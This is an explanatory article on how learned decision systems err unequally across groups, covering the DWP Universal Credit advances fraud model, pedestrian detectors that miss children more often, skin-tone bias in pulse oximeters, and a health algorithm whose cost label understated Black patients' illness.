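# Discriminatory errors in systems controlled by learned models, and what they do to individuals

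## What a learned control system is and how its errors are counted

In a learned control system, a model trained on data decides or influences how an organisation or a machine treats a person. Banks use such systems to grant loans, employers to rank applicants, welfare offices to choose which claims to check, and cars to brake for pedestrians. In some systems an official makes the final decision, while others act automatically. All of them make errors, and the errors often affect some groups more than others. Research grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that a tool US courts used to predict reoffending had wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

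### From input to action

Most of these systems share a simple structure, which Baumann (2025) formalizes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. For each person *i*, the decision maker knows a list of characteristics, *x*, and wants to know an outcome *Y*, such as whether the person will repay a loan. *Y* is unknown at the time of the decision, so a model estimates it from the characteristics, *ŷ = f(x)*. The function *f* is learned from past cases in which both the characteristics and the recorded outcome, called the label, are available. A decision rule then turns the estimate, or score, into an action. In the simplest form, the system acts if the score exceeds a threshold *τ* that is the same for everyone (*ŷ > τ*). Baumann gives several reasons why the estimate is usually imperfect: the data may measure a characteristic badly, lack an important variable, or include past decisions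 that carry old biases.

In practice, a person may also check the output before it takes effect. The results of the action become new data, which someone later uses to retrain or judge the model.

A British welfare model shows the whole sequence. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and new claimants who cannot wait for the first payment may ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. According to the tool's public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* uses live data from the claim to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. The department trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests. Requests that score above a threshold go to an official, who approves or declines the payment, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel. The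 official does not see the score or learn that the model produced the referral. The department also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, because otherwise it could not find out how much fraud the model misses. It retrains the model when performance drops or when a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups.

This model selects requests for a closer look before payment; it does not accuse anyone of a crime. In a written answer of October 2026, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department stated that it uses no machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. Its use of models may widen, since IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department is testing one to pick existing claims for review, again with staff making every decision.

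Automatic emergency braking in a car goes through the same steps much faster. The input is a stream of camera images, often with radar. The model, trained on images in which people have marked the pedestrians, scores how likely a patch of the image is to contain a person. If the score is above a threshold, the car brakes. The decision gets hardly any human check, since the system exists for moments when the driver has not reacted.

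Older systems follow rules that somebody wrote by hand. A benefit office might refer every request that gives a bank account already used on another claim, and a parking sensor might stop the car when anything comes within thirty centimetres. Such rules can do great harm, as in Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which Baumann lists among the well-known cases of algorithmic injustice. It calculated false welfare debts with a fixed formula that averaged a year's income over fortnights. Hand-written rules can also discriminate. A program that researchers wrote in the 1980s to apply the British Nationality Act reproduced the Act's principle that a man is the father only of his legitimate children, while a woman is the mother of all of hers. But anyone with access to that program could read the rule and object to it. A learned system's rule is a set of numbers fitted to past cases rather than written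 by a person. There are often far too many numbers to read, so people mostly find out how the system treats different groups by counting outcomes.

### What "prejudice" means of a machine

A model does not hold attitudes toward people in the way a prejudiced person does. When people call a model prejudiced, they may mean either of two things about its results.

One is a learned association between a group and a judgement. Membership of the group, or a characteristic common among its members, pushes a person's score up or down by more than their own circumstances justify. Austria's public employment service, for example, used an algorithm to score job seekers on their prospects. According to Baumann, the algorithm systematically gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes.

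The other is worse accuracy, where the model gets the group's cases wrong more often but doesn't necessarily lean towards a particular verdict. The chart of harms in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* includes a skin-cancer detector that works less well on darker skin, and vehicle systems that fail to detect pedestrians because of their skin colour.

Neither requires intent. Developers typically tune a model for accuracy and efficiency across all cases, and a small group has little effect on that total. Leaving group membership out of the inputs does not rule out a disparity either, as the advances model shows. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, looked into complaints about the model. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)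 reported assurances, based partly on classified material, that neither nationality nor anything similar is a risk factor in the model. Yet DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals.

The department's partial explanation is that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may share characteristics with the honest requests of a particular group. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it while the department withholds the list of characteristics. If it is right, honest people attract suspicion because criminals imitate them. The IMA concluded that the safeguards work and that the EU and European Economic Area citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. That conclusion and the figure of 2.27 may both be right,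 because the IMA considered only those citizens, while the figure covers everyone without UK nationality.

Lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American law calls disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying the same rule to everyone even though it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their year of birth discriminates directly. One that filters applicants by distance from the workplace may have a disparate impact on ethnic minorities in a segregated city.

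### Counting the errors in 10,000 claims

Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The 490 honest claims that the model flags are false positives. The 40 fraudulent claims that it doesn't flag are false negatives, or misses. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the model flags, 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, 160 out of 650, or just under 25%. About three in four flagged claims are therefore honest, even though the model flags only 5% of honest claims.

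Both statements are true, and public argument about these systems often slides from one to the other. The difference comes from the base rate, which is how common fraud is to begin with. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small percentage of them is still a large number of people. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of fraud that the model catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

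$$\text{precision} = \frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}$$

If *c* and *f* stay the same, a base rate of 6.8% would raise precision to 54%, and a base rate of 0.2% would lower it to 3%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because this model classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, while an office that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

Real base rates depend heavily on what is counted. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts fraud at 2.2% of all benefit spending, 6.8% of Universal Credit spending, and practically none of State Pension spending. 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims were overpaid, a figure that counts claims rather than money and includes honest mistakes and the department's own errors.

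The department also runs a large programme of Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims that it considers at risk of being wrong. Of the claims reviewed in 2024–25, 20% were incorrect, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). This is a precision figure, though not one for a learned model, since the only such model the department had deployed by then was for advances. The department's random sampling found about the same share of claims overpaid, which suggests that the targeting did little better than choosing claims at random. The comparison is rough, because the two exercises may not define an error in quite the same way.

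DWP does not publish a precision figure for the advances model, but it reports that fraud is 2.9 times as common among requests the model rates high-risk as in a random comparison sample. The invented model above does far better, at about twelve times the base rate. If 2% of advance requests were fraudulent, a factor of 2.9 would mean a precision of about 6%, so about 94 of every 100 people referred would be honest. The true base rate may be higher, in which case the precision would be higher too. The department also treats a referral as correct when the official refuses payment, so if the official refuses an honest request, the statistics count that mistake as a success for the model.

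The kind of error that harms individuals depends on the system. In benefit fraud detection, a false positive harms the claimant, while a miss costs the taxpayer. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the miss endangers that person, while a false positive makes the car brake unnecessarily. When a system selects people for help, such as rental assistance, a miss harms the person in need. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses.

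### Splitting the count by group

Now divide the same 10,000 claims between two groups with practically the same base rate. The model catches 80% of the fraud in each.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims | 7,800 | 2,000 | 9,800 |
| Honest claims flagged | 234 | 256 | 490 |
| False positive rate | 3.0% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Fraudulent claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 128 | 32 | 160 |
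| Precision | 35% | 11% | 25% |

The right-hand column is the same as before. An office that looked only at its totals would report a false positive rate of 5% and miss that an honest member of group B is more than four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as an honest member of group A. Group B files a fifth of the claims and receives over half of the wrongful flags. The difference between the two false positive rates, 9.8 percentage points, is an error gap. Fraud is almost equally common in the two groups, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the gap. When base rates do differ, equal error rates conflict with calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same probability in every group.

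The department's fairness assessment compares groups only by ratios and gives no false positive rates. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. Wrongful referrals per request must therefore have been more than 2.80 times as common in the older group. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals (0.97 times, a difference that chance could explain). Despite this similar precision, if fraud is rare in both groups, honest claimants who were non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely to be wrongly referred as honest UK nationals.

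DWP judged that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce disparities by age and nationality. It considers a result good if referral rates and correct referrals move in the same direction, which is a lenient test. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1. But the model referred couples 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and was right about them only 0.24 times as often. A model that closely tracked the fraud in each group would have referred far fewer couples.

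### A group's rate and one person's case

An error rate describes thousands of decisions rather than any one claimant's case. The model wrongly flags 256 of the 2,000 honest people in group B, and the other 1,744 notice nothing. At group A's error rate, it would still wrongly flag 60 of them, so the gap between the groups accounts for the other 196, but nobody can tell which people those are. A member of group B can therefore prove that the system errs more often on people like them, but not that this disparity caused their own wrongful flag. The 234 honest people flagged in group A have the same complaint about their treatment, but cannot cite a higher error rate for their group.

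Individual fairness is a separate concept that covers part of what group error rates leave out. Baumann explains that it compares the outcomes of people who are similar by some chosen measure, regardless of group. A system could have identical error rates for every group and still treat two nearly identical applicants differently.

Rates also count every false positive equally, however much it harms the person. The department reports that requests which the model rated high-risk and an official then approved took a median of one day longer than requests that no fraud control had picked out. This is partly reassuring, but the median doesn't show the longest waits, and the calculation leaves out honest people whose requests the official refused. A day's delay is also harder on someone who asked for the advance to buy food than on someone with savings.

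Researchers have to talk to people to learn about that side of an error. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 Universal Credit claimants who had been through a Targeted Case Review, in what they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. Such interviews can show what a review requires of a claimant and where the procedure goes wrong, but 22 are too few to estimate how often it goes wrong.

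## How vehicles and medical devices sense some people less well

A car or a medical device has to measure a person before a model can score them, and the measurement can be worse for some people than for others. Researchers have studied this closely in the cameras that cars use to detect pedestrians and in pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin of a finger. One cause is under-representation, when the data used to develop a device include few people of a certain kind. Another is physical. A small body, such as a child's, fills fewer pixels in an image, and dark skin absorbs more light. More data can help with under-representation, but it doesn't change these physical differences.

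### From the camera image to the brakes

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual chain of software in an automated vehicle. Perception modules detect the objects around the car, prediction modules estimate where those objects will go, planning modules choose a path that avoids them, and a control system steers and brakes.

The detector processes one image at a time and proposes many rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, so a pedestrian whose box scores 0.2 is missed if the threshold is 0.25. Raising the threshold therefore removes the pedestrians the detector is least sure about. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found that YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, missed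 6% of pedestrians when every box counted, 20% at a threshold of 0.25 and 62% at 0.75. The miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained on pedestrian images, rose only from 1% to 11%.

The people a pedestrian detector misses tend to include those who appear small, dark or partly hidden. A small figure has little visible shape for the detector to use, and at night a person in dark clothes may hardly stand out from the background. Hidden legs, as when someone steps out from behind a parked car, raise the risk more than other hidden body parts. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate rose by an average of 21 percentage points when something covered an ankle, knee or hip, compared with 12 points for an arm or shoulder joint and 5 for part of the head.

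Tracking software links the detections from successive images into one moving object and estimates its speed and direction. If a person drops out of every other image, or changes class, the estimate suffers. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to an account that Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) quote in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, its software had classified the victim "as an unknown object, as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle", with varying predictions of the path ahead. The planner brakes when a predicted path crosses the car's own, so it depends entirely on what the earlier modules pass on. (Some experimental planners use language models, whose decisions to yield vary with the described pedestrian's disability, gender or ethnicity, as Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues found in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in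 Pedestrian Yielding* (2026).)

A late detection costs distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so half a second is about 7 metres. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs another 12 metres to stop. Suppose the car detects an adult just in time to stop short. If it detects a child in the same place half a second later, it reaches the child with 7 metres of braking still to do, and hits at

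$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2 \cdot a \cdot v \cdot t} = \sqrt{2 \times 8 \times 13.9 \times 0.5} \approx 10.5 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 38 km/h. Here *a* is the braking rate, *v* the initial speed and *t* the delay. Half a second costs so much because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

### Who the detectors miss

Researchers test a pedestrian detector by running it on street images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and counting how many it misses. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tested 33 methods of the time this way. The 24 most accurate all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. The test was small, with 589 marked pedestrians, 7% of them children, and it relied on a single annotator.

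Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran a much larger test. They tried eight off-the-shelf detectors, four for general objects and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four sets taken by car-mounted cameras in Europe and the United States. Two annotators independently labelled age and gender, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. Skin-tone labels already existed for the American set, the only one with enough dark-skinned pedestrians to compare. The researchers kept only figures at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, so the results concern people whom a detector ought to find. A pedestrian counted as found if the overlap between the detector's box and the marked box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

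The latest version of the study gives these average miss rates:

| Share of pedestrians missed | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Dark skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Light skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |

The detectors missed children more often than adults, by 20 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant (chance would rarely produce one that large) in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so one badly trained model cannot be the reason. Greater accuracy doesn't close the gap either. Cascade R-CNN missed only 5% of adults but 27% of children, while the much weaker MGAN missed 34% and 47%. The evidence is limited by the small number of children, 591 against 19,524 adults, with only 68 in the dataset shot entirely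 at night. Li and colleagues found the same gap when they repeated the comparison with fewer adults, which suggests that the larger number of adults didn't produce it, but the sample of children was still small.

The detectors' miss rates for women and men differed by about one percentage point overall, which could be due to chance. At night the gap grew to 3.4 points, and six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men. Clothing and average height are possible reasons, but the labels include neither.

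The evidence on skin tone has changed. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, reported that detectors were uniformly worse at detecting pedestrians with skin in the darker half of the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The first version of Li and colleagues' study was titled *Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street*. In the latest version, light-skinned pedestrians were missed more often, by an average of 0.44 points. Three of the general-purpose detectors missed them significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points.

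Pathiraja and colleagues got conflicting results from one collection of 32,000 photographs. Their detector did best on the lightest skin and worst on the darkest, but when they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on dark skin by most measures. In a driving simulator, where they could change the pedestrian without changing the street, skin tone made little difference, though the simulator had just one figure per skin tone, with only the face and hands bare. The evidence that automated vehicles fail to detect people because of their skin colour, a harm the Future of Privacy Forum lists, is therefore much weaker at present than the evidence that they fail to detect children.

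### Too small or too rare?

Children are rare in street images. They make up 3% of the pedestrians whose age Li and colleagues labelled, and Brandão points out that many are in school when such pictures are taken. Because there are so few children, a detector's errors on them have little effect on its overall accuracy.

Children are also smaller than adults. The height of a figure in an image is proportional to the person's real height divided by their distance, so a child of 1.10 metres at 31 metres looks as tall as an adult of 1.75 metres at 50 metres. If a detector needs a certain number of pixels to recognise a person, a car doing 50 km/h will detect the child 19 metres, or 1.3 seconds, later than the adult. On an open road, the car still has room to stop. Pathiraja and colleagues found in a simulator that detectors did worse on child-sized figures in all weathers, but not close to the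 car, which fits this explanation. However, Brandão found a gap between children and adults even in a test he had restricted to near views to limit the effect of size.

Comparing children with adults whose figures are equally tall in the image would separate the two causes. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran a similar test for posture rather than age. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and worked out each person's posture from marked joints. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with legs apart or bent, as in walking. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 3 points more often than people seen from the front. The researchers then dropped every figure less than 110 pixels tall, about half of the total. No gap changed direction, and averaged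 across the detectors, none changed by more than 1.4 points. Posture therefore matters whatever the size of the figure. The researchers did not label age, so their results don't show whether the gap between children and adults would also remain after small figures were removed.

The detectors missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, even though straight arms outnumber bent arms three to one in these images, so rarity does not fully explain the errors linked to posture. At a threshold of 0.75, extra training on pedestrian images cut YOLOv12-S's gap between standing and walking people from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but widened its gap between side and rear views from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

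### A benchmark is not a street

A manufacturer could fairly object that none of these tests used a complete vehicle on the road. A car that missed a quarter of all adults in plain view would be unfit for the road, and the systems on sale use more information than a single photograph.

Many automated vehicles carry lidar and radar, which measure distance with laser pulses and radio waves respectively. Combining sensors improves detection overall. On nuScenes, a standard collection of driving data, the best combined system scored 77.9 out of 100 for accuracy across all types of object, against 69.0 for lidar alone and 56.2 for cameras alone, according to the survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). But the same survey found only marginal gains for pedestrians on another benchmark, and these scores don't distinguish between groups of people. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness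 should affect it less than it affects cameras. A person's size still matters, because a child of 1.10 metres presents roughly 40% of the area of an adult of 1.75 metres and so reflects correspondingly fewer laser points.

A moving car also gets many chances to detect the same person. If it takes ten images a second and each is an independent try, a detector with the average miss rates in the table would miss an adult in five consecutive images (half a second) 0.08% of the time, and a child 1.6% of the time. Both figures are small, but the child's risk is now over twenty times the adult's instead of about twice. Real misses are not independent, since a child behind a parked car stays hidden from one image to the next, so repeated images will help less than this calculation suggests.

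The evidence for an age gap in camera-based detection is strong, but its effect on injuries is unknown. Establishing whether detection gaps lead to injuries would require a count of injuries by age, sex and skin tone, set against how often automated vehicles encounter people in each group. No such count seems to have appeared by late 2026. Tandon and colleagues collected publicly documented incidents with deployed vehicles but did not break them down by group, and most of the incidents concern cars that stopped in the wrong place, such as one that blocked an ambulance in Austin. The comparison would also need figures for human drivers. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield.

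### How an oximeter turns light into a number

Researchers have measured the error of pulse oximeters on patients. Sampling blood from an artery is the accurate way to find out how much oxygen it carries. That is often painful and captures a single moment, as *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* explains, so hospitals rely on oximeters for continuous monitoring.

An oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger. Blood absorbs the two colours in different proportions depending on how much oxygen it carries. With every heartbeat a little more arterial blood enters the finger, and the transmitted light changes slightly. For each colour, the device divides this change, Δ*T*, by the average transmission, *T̄*. Dividing removes anything that dims the light by a constant factor, such as a thick finger. It then takes the ratio of the two results and converts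 it into a reading:

$$R = \frac{\Delta T_{\text{red}} / \bar{T}_{\text{red}}}{\Delta T_{\text{IR}} / \bar{T}_{\text{IR}}}, \qquad SpO_2 = C_1 - C_2 R$$

*SpO₂* is the estimated oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The manufacturer finds the constants *C₁* and *C₂* by measuring *R* in volunteers while taking arterial blood samples from them. The formula is in effect a learned model with two parameters, and the saturations measured in the blood samples are its training labels.

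Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) explain in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* that melanin, the pigment in skin, doesn't cancel out in the ratio because it absorbs some wavelengths more strongly than others. The red diode emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The light that gets through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, at which oxygenated and deoxygenated blood absorb more similar amounts of light. This lowers *R*, which makes the oxygen reading too high.

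About 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, so the constants suit light skin. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers would change the constants, but Benner and colleagues argue that no single pair of constants suits everyone. A device calibrated mostly on dark skin would read too low on light skin and raise false alarms. They would rather replace the diodes with single-wavelength light sources such as lasers. They estimate that this would cut cases of low oxygen that the device misses by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients. They extrapolated those figures from two group averages, so the estimate still needs testing on real devices.

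### How often low oxygen stays hidden

Occult hypoxaemia occurs when a patient's arterial saturation is below 88% but the oximeter shows a safe value of 92% or more. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to its higher rate in Black patients than in white patients, and later studies, several of which Benner and colleagues review, found a difference in the same direction. In one of the reviewed studies, by Henry and colleagues, a single measurement missed low oxygen in 6.2% of Black and 3.6% of white hospital patients, and repeated measurements reduced these rates to 1.8% and 1.2%. Chesley and colleagues found rates of 7.9% in Black patients and 2.9% in white patients. Parr and colleagues pooled the literature and estimated that Black patients had 1.84 times the risk of white patients.

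The average error behind these figures is small. In the pooled data, oximeters overestimated saturation by 1.16 points in Black patients and 0.44 in white patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then among patients whose oximeter shows 94%, the share who are really below 88% is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{94 - 88 - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *μ* is the average error, *σ* its standard deviation and *Φ* the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 14% for Black and 7% for white patients. The higher average alone would raise the white patients' 7% to only about 10%. The rest comes from the wider scatter of the readings.

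Most of these studies had only race as a crude stand-in for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with an optical instrument. They tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's health service had lent to covid patients at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 people in 24 intensive care units with arterial samples taken at the same moment. At the same true saturation, readings for patients with dark skin were on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than for patients with light skin.

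Patients in the home scheme were told to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or below. When true saturation was 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of samples from light-skinned patients and 7.6% to 62.2% of samples from dark-skinned patients, depending on the model. All five models missed low oxygen more often in dark-skinned patients, by a factor of 2.3 to 7.1. These patients also had fewer false alarms, because the devices gave higher readings for darker skin at the same true saturation. At high saturations, where all five models read too low, this made the readings more accurate for darker skin. The gap may be smaller for people at home, because intensive care patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can worsen the skin-tone error.

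### What the regulators require

According to Martin and colleagues, the international standard for oximeters calls for tests on only ten people and has no requirement on skin tone. Its only measure of accuracy is overall error, which hardly changed with skin tone in their study even where miss rates differed severalfold. A revision was under way in January 2026. Britain's regulator does not approve devices itself. It expects manufacturers to follow the standard but does not require them to.

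In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing on diverse skin tones, but few manufacturers showed that they had done so. A study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, reported by Sleep Review, searched the FDA's public clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them.

In January 2025 the FDA published a stricter proposal, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which recommends at least 150 participants, objective measurements of skin tone, and limits on how far the error may vary with it. In April 2026 the proposal's page on the agency's website was still marked "Draft" and "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not bind manufacturers. Martin and colleagues also consider the limit too loose. It would accept a variation of 1.5 points between light and dark skin,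 about as much as the worst of their five devices showed, so a device could pass and still miss low oxygen far more often in dark-skinned patients.

### When another system uses the reading

Doctors can weigh an oximeter reading against how the patient looks and breathes, but an automatic system may have only the reading. Sleep clinics, for example, judge how severe a patient's sleep apnoea is by counting the breathing interruptions that come with a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study by the hospital group Mass General Brigham in which this method detected roughly 20% fewer of the interruptions visible in the airflow in Black participants than in white participants. A patient whose count falls below a cut-off as a result may get a milder diagnosis or none.

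Some ventilators automatically adjust the oxygen supply to keep the oximeter reading on target. If the target is 92% and the oximeter reads 1.5 points too high, the machine will hold the patient at 90.5%. The log will record 92%, so nobody reviewing it will find the error. This example is a calculation rather than a trial result, and the studies above did not test such controllers. Premature babies would have the most at stake. The review *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* cites large trials in which relatively small differences in the oxygen target changed how many babies developed a disease of the retina. Too much oxygen promotes that disease, and too little is dangerous in other ways.

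Hospitals also use learned warning scores, which combine heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and other signs to predict which patients will deteriorate. If the oxygen reading is falsely high, the score underestimates the patient's risk. The reading also carries information about the patient's ethnicity. *Bias in vital signs?* trained models to predict ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, and scored them by the area under the curve, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.72 with saturation from an oximeter, but only 0.60 with saturation from arterial blood. A warning score could in principle use this information about skin colour to correct the reading. It could just as well associate the information with any difference in how hospitals treated Black and white patients in its training records.

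## How records of past decisions teach a model to discriminate

A model can learn to discriminate even when every measurement it receives is correct. A model trained on hospital bills or arrests may predict future bills or arrests very well. The injustice arises when an organisation treats those predictions as measures of illness or crime, because a bill also depends on how easily the patient could get treatment, and an arrest on where the police were patrolling.

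### When cost stands in for illness

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to identify the patients likely to need the most care. By industry estimates, such algorithms are applied to about 200 million people a year. Outsiders rarely get to examine one, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analyses one of the largest, using its inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of an academic hospital, along with their later health records and costs. The hospital automatically put forward patients scoring in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

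The algorithm takes in a year of insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It is trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The score was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in that following year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

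The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than a white one. Less of the money went on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people may struggle to get transport or time off work, and Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost correctly will underestimate how ill people are when the system spends less on them than on others who are equally ill.

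Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the top threshold, so they looked over-represented, and a headcount would not have exposed the problem. To estimate what their share should have been, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair to swap were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. The calculation uses illnesses from the year the score was meant to predict, which is information no model could have had in advance.

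Retraining gives a more realistic idea of what a different label can do. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kinds of input, changed only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
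| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled when the label changed from total cost to chronic conditions, but the group then accounted for less of the spending. That matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. Cost was a defensible label for that purpose and the usual one in the industry. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to predict illness instead. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the records may understate how ill they were.

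The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Training on a label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The hospital's doctors had corrected far less of the disparity. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with the same scores, and chance could explain the difference.

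Good labels take effort to collect, but a small sample may be enough to show that a label is bad. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three labels on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and identified the least biased one.

A developer who has only the cost label can sometimes do better by giving the model fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost from a synthetic version of the hospital's data. One used all 150 inputs, while the other left out past costs and demographics and used only 128 measures of current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

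### Why deleting sex or ethnicity does not remove it

The hospital algorithm produced a racial disparity without receiving the patients' race. When the label is a human decision, such as whether to admit or hire someone, a model can also learn the prejudice of the people who decided. In the 1980s, a British medical school trained a program on its staff's earlier choices among applicants (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*). The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their choices. A British medical journal described the program as "merely reflecting that already in the system".

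Deleting the applicant's sex from such records leaves other details that correlate with it. Amazon's recruiting tool, which the company abandoned, penalised applications from women's colleges. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites the tool as an example of how a model can learn old biases when past hiring decisions are used as a stand-in for success at work. The name of a women's college reveals an applicant's sex almost as clearly as stating it would. An employer could delete the college as well, but weaker clues would remain, and several of them together can reveal sex as well as one strong clue.

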